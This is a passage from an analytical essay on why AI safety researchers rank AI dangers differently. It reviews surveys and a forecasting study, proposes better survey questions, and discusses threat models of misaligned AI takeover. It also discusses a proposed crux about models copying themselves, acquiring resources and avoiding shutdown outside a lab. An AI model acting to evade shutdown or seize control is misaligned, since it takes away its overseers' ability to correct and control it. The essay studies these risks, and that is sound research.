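Dalrymple is the best example of comparative advantage. In 2022 he wanted to use mathematical proofs to contain dangerous AI. By 2026 he wanted trustworthy AI systems to use similar proofs to cooperate against rogue ones. His purpose changed, but he kept the method he knew well. He also advises staff at AI companies to push for better training methods, and people working on policy to seek an international agreement to limit misuse. His list of dangers is the same in both cases, so skills and opportunities explain part of what he recommends.

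Tom Davidson ranks coups second to AI takeover, so neglect explains his work on coups better than it explains his ranking. The real test of that explanation would come if hundreds of others started working on coups too, which hasn't happened. One of the two main themes he names is the speed of AI progress, which matters as much for misalignment as for coups.

Neglect is a less convincing explanation for Aschenbrenner's turn towards national security. In his 2023 post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he estimated that about 300 people were researching alignment and perhaps 100,000 were making AI more capable. A year later he still thought alignment had far too few serious researchers, yet he devoted much of *Situational Awareness* to China and security.

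His investment fund invites suspicion because it bets on AI, and so does well when people believe AI will soon transform the world. Dubach quotes him as saying that investors could make perhaps a hundred times their money if markets fully priced in artificial general intelligence. But the fund could profit from that belief whether he feared Chinese spies, war or misalignment most. He also warned OpenAI's board about spies before he had a fund. By his own account, he gave up nearly a million dollars in OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This shows he was willing to pay for the freedom to speak, but it doesn't test his ranking. Support for a policy that would clearly hurt the fund would be better evidence. His call for a government takeover of the laboratories may be an example, but Dubach suggests that the fund is a way to profit before such a takeover.

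Critics make broader claims about money. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that a speculative bubble inflates talk of existential risk, which mostly distracts people from the growing power of technology companies. Axios reported that after Hubinger's statement in September, many people suspected "fear marketing" ahead of a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Hubinger had published similar worries the year before, which the listing can't explain. Nor can a theory about the whole industry explain why people with similar stakes in it fear different things. Garriga-Alonso suspects that people exaggerate the problem they work on to protect their jobs and feel important. He acted consistently with that criticism when he quit, but this doesn't show that those who stayed are exaggerating.

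Dalrymple gave similar figures to two audiences, LessWrong readers in January and podcast listeners months later. But he wants people who talk to politicians to emphasize that an enemy's AI might be far ahead, more than the danger from the politicians' own AI. A politician who heard only that warning might think Dalrymple feared war most, though a first strike is only one of five dangers he rates equally. Aschenbrenner's emphasis could mislead readers in the same way, because he spent whole chapters on his case against China and put his ranking in a footnote.

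### Why these cases can't show how common disagreement is

Hubinger and Greenblatt, Aschenbrenner and Leike, and the other people compared so far are not a random sample. Most are useful examples because they disagree about something. Suppose a field contains 1,000 pairs of researchers who agree about alignment. Someone looking for six pairs with different rankings could find them whether 500 pairs disagreed or only 20 did, so finding six doesn't show how common such disagreement is.

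Comparing only people who agree about alignment also hides how much alignment matters. A shared *m* can't explain why two people's rankings differ, so the explanation has to be politics, values or something else. Similarly, someone who compared only basketball players of equal height might conclude that height doesn't matter in basketball. MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagreed more about alignment, and that disagreement explained most of the gap between them.

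Reported changes of mind have a similar selection problem. Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso attracted attention because it is news when an AI safety researcher becomes more optimistic. A researcher who quietly lowered their *m* by ten points but kept the same ranking and the same job would probably never appear in an article, though their case would be just as important for testing whether alignment is a crux. People who write long essays may also have more unusual views than colleagues who don't.

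A fairer test would ask everyone in a defined group, such as all the authors at a conference, the same questions about *m*, *g* and *s* on the same date. It would separately ask what they work on and why. Asking them again after an event like the July attack would show how many changed their view of alignment, and how many of those also changed their ranking.

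## What do surveys of larger groups show?

Nobody appears to have published a survey that compares researchers' views on how hard alignment is with the same researchers' rankings of AI risks. Several studies have covered one topic or the other. They show that researchers often disagree about the ranking, but provide much less evidence about why.

### How safety researchers ranked the dangers in 2020

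Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked the most direct question about ranking. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
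- Many AIs that learned to seek influence during training bring about a catastrophe (Christiano's second kind of failure).
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence (his first kind).
- Humans fight a war that wouldn't have been catastrophic without AI.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.
- Something else happens.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". The median total for the three scenarios about misaligned AI was 50%, so these safety researchers attributed only about half of the expected catastrophes to misalignment.

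Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Depending on the scenario, answers differed from the average by 9 to 18 percentage points. That is between a third and two thirds of the difference if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different scenario (about 28 points). Most respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (certainty).

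These results help with the selection problem, because Clarke and colleagues didn't choose respondents because they disagreed. But their question doesn't measure how difficult respondents think alignment is. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 40% and the chance of one from war or misuse at 40%, while another puts each at 1%. Both would say misalignment would cause half of all AI catastrophes, although the first is far more pessimistic about misalignment.

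When a reader asked whether the answers were correlated, the authors reported only weak correlations between some scenarios. If one general belief about alignment drove all the answers, we might expect people who gave a high figure to one misalignment scenario to give high figures to the other two. The weak correlations are only slight evidence against a single cause, because the shares all come out of the same 100% and respondents skipped any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

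Another reader calculated from the figures that research on cooperation would be about half as valuable as research on the hardest alignment problems. One author doubted that this followed, since better cooperation might prevent both war and misalignment.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* is now mainly of historical interest. It came before ChatGPT, and its scenarios overlapped. It also had no separate option for a dictatorship, so respondents could only have counted one under misuse or "something else". In a comment on the LessWrong copy, one of the authors advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

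### What AI researchers in general think

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed a much larger population in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 responses of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Most of them weren't safety researchers.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That 13-point difference from wording alone is a reason not to read much into small differences between two people's published odds.

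Survey respondents also rated how much concern several dangers deserved. More than half thought that AI-driven misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. DailyAI, a news site, reported that deepfakes worried the most respondents, at 86%. These ratings don't rank the risks, because someone can be extremely concerned about both deepfakes and authoritarian control. Many people may also worry about deepfakes because they already exist rather than because they could end civilisation.

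Grace and colleagues also asked how hard the alignment problem was compared with other problems in AI, and most respondents thought it was harder. "Harder" is as ambiguous here as elsewhere, but the survey did roughly measure both how hard respondents thought alignment was and how much they worried about particular risks. The published totals give only the number of people who chose each answer, so they don't show whether those who found alignment hardest worried less about authoritarian control.

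A later survey suggests that extinction isn't a prominent concern for most AI researchers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam, October 2025) describes how a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them, and answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked for a number and still not think of it when asked what worries them.

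### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for beliefs that might explain people's level of concern. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

Respondents who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself were more likely to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

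The first outlook resembles LeCun's optimism more than Pope's. People in Field's sample who thought AI was controllable tended to find catastrophic risks overstated in general, whereas Pope still fears dictators. But Field didn't ask them to compare dangers, and some may have taken "catastrophic risks" to mean only a robot uprising. In an optional comment, one respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI.

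Familiarity with safety research was also related to concern. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that people overstate the risks was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity may not cause concern at all, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

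Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds. He gave each respondent one of four texts at random, including a passage from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The respondents' views moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that any text had an effect. But a short passage is a weak test. Dalrymple, for example, changed his mind after long conversations with AI models.

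The study provides little evidence about safety researchers. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of his sample, and every average he gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. People who already found the subject interesting may also have been more likely to reply. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raises the same problem with two older surveys, since people who think the question is stupid may not answer.

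### Eight weeks of argument

Survey respondents may have formed their opinions in minutes. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

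The institute called this an adversarial collaboration. Participants read each other's arguments, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments well.

The debate changed the two groups' forecasts little. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave the growing political response to AI as their reason, so some of that fall was unrelated to the debate.

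The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

### How much would one answer settle?

The institute's main measure of a crux, its "value of discrimination", estimates how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. The best crux in the study was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory.

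There were 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. On this question, the pair in the middle of the range were "Blake", a sceptic, and "Yael", who was worried. (Both names are invented to protect their privacy.) These were their forecasts of an existential catastrophe:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before knowing the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
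| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Blake saw a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael saw a 31.5% chance. The institute averages these by converting them to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives 22.2%.
2. It weights the two possible gaps by that probability. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.
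3. It compares this with the original gap of 22.7 points. The answer should remove about 1 point, or just under 5% of the disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues give slightly different results, 21.48 points and 5.35%, probably because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

A discovery of dangerous abilities would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, since it would alarm Yael much more than Blake. The question narrows the gap on average only because both expect a negative answer, which would reassure Yael. The July 2026 attack doesn't settle the question by itself, because a positive answer requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things in the wild.

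Other questions would be expected to widen the gap. The one expected to widen it most was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say that their estimated probability of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the typical worried participant would become much less worried, but most sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts at all. For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

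Participants also disagreed about what the same event would imply for risk. Ten of the 22 said they would raise their risk forecasts if AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year, eight said they would lower them, and four said they would not change them. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

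These results give reason to doubt one-sentence explanations of a disagreement. Davidson and Aschenbrenner's clearest crux may be whether military robots would obey the law or only the president, but nobody has measured how much of their disagreement would disappear if they agreed on it. It could well be 5%, with the rest spread over many smaller beliefs about generals, courts and China.

However, the 5% figure combines the effect of an answer with the chance of getting that answer by 2030, so a very important crux can still score low. The participants also did not forecast what would happen if several cruxes came true together. A critic writes in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* that the study listed cruxes better than similar projects did, but that the cruxes still don't help him improve his model of the world.

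Better questions may exist. In a related study, *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions. The questions that would be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. But only eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were.

### What if somebody solved alignment?

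One proposed crux comes close to testing the effect of alignment difficulty. The institute asked participants to imagine that by 2030 researchers had found a theoretical solution to alignment, one that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. The median worried participant would have lowered their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't have changed theirs. Both groups gave such a solution only a 5% chance, so it scored poorly as a crux despite its large effect on the worried group's estimate.

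For the worried group, beliefs about alignment accounted for most of the total risk. In the break-even model, a drop to 2% could easily make a power grab the top-ranked risk, but the study can't show whether the drop changed anyone's ranking. Its definition of existential catastrophe excludes a dictatorship that leaves most people alive and the economy running. Greenblatt made a related objection in the comments on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). He found the focus on extinction confusing because he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

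A separate questionnaire in the same study covered more dangers. These are some of the median estimates for events before 2100:

| Outcome | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI makes human life much worse | 2% | 4% |

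The last row covers a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, probably the nearest thing in the table to a terrible dictatorship. The worried group thought AI was six times as likely to intentionally cause extinction as people were to cause such a fall by misusing AI. The sceptics thought a fall caused by misuse was 200 times as likely as intentional extinction by AI. The two groups ranked these dangers in opposite orders by probability alone, as the break-even model would predict for people with such different values of *m*.

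That is the best evidence in these studies that *m* and rankings are correlated at the group level, but it has two serious weaknesses. The institute picked participants because they disagreed about extinction, and the medians don't show how any one person ranked the dangers. The institute's summary says that members of the same group disagreed about which dangers were most likely.

Optimism about alignment was also only one reason for the sceptics' low estimates. Some expected people to solve it, but others stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, or thought 2100 was too soon. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, not far below the worried group's 40%. So a low *m* for this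 century may reflect a person's timeline more than how hard they think alignment is.

### The questions a survey would need

Each study is missing at least one part of the comparison:

| Study | Alignment difficulty | Ranking of dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Not asked | Relative probabilities, but no separate option for dictatorship |
| Grace and colleagues | Compared with other AI problems | Concern about each danger separately |
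| Field | Related beliefs, such as whether people can turn AI off | Not asked |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Effect of a theoretical solution | Group medians for several dangers |

A better survey could put these questions to the same people:

1. If a company built superintelligence in 2032 with today's level of safety work, how likely is it that the AI would have aims its developers didn't intend?
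2. How would your answer change if the company had five more years, or made ten times the effort?
3. If the AI did have such aims, how likely is it that it would take control from humans?
4. If AI obeyed its owners instead, how likely is a coup in the leading country, and how likely is domination by a foreign autocracy?
5. How likely are a gradual loss of human influence and an attack that kills many millions?
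6. How bad would each of these outcomes be compared with a misaligned takeover?
7. Taking probability and severity together, in what order do you place them?
8. In what order would you place them if you learned that alignment was easy, and if you learned that it was nearly impossible?

The seventh question has to be separate because, if researchers calculated each ranking from a respondent's probabilities, alignment difficulty would help predict the ranking by arithmetic alone. The eighth question would show whether respondents think alignment is a crux for them, although people can be wrong about how they would react.

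Researchers could then calculate how well a person's view of alignment predicts their ranking. In an invented example, 40 of the 50 respondents who think alignment is hard rank misaligned takeover first, compared with 15 of the 50 who think it is easy. Somebody who knew nothing about the respondents would do best to guess "takeover first" for all of them, and would be right 55 times out of 100. If they knew each respondent's view of alignment, they could guess "takeover first" only for those who think it is hard, and would be right 75 times. Researchers could repeat this with respondents' views on coups or on how bad dictatorship would be, and see which view improves the guesses most.

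Such a survey would need only about 85 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, and Clarke and colleagues got 75 replies from safety and governance researchers alone. Researchers might also be able to run much of it with an existing panel. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about several dangers, including losses from cybercrime and the chance that large economies slide into authoritarianism. The panel answered many of these questions under different scenarios for AI progress. The institute could add scenarios in which alignment turns out to be easy or hard and ask the same people to forecast the dangers again.
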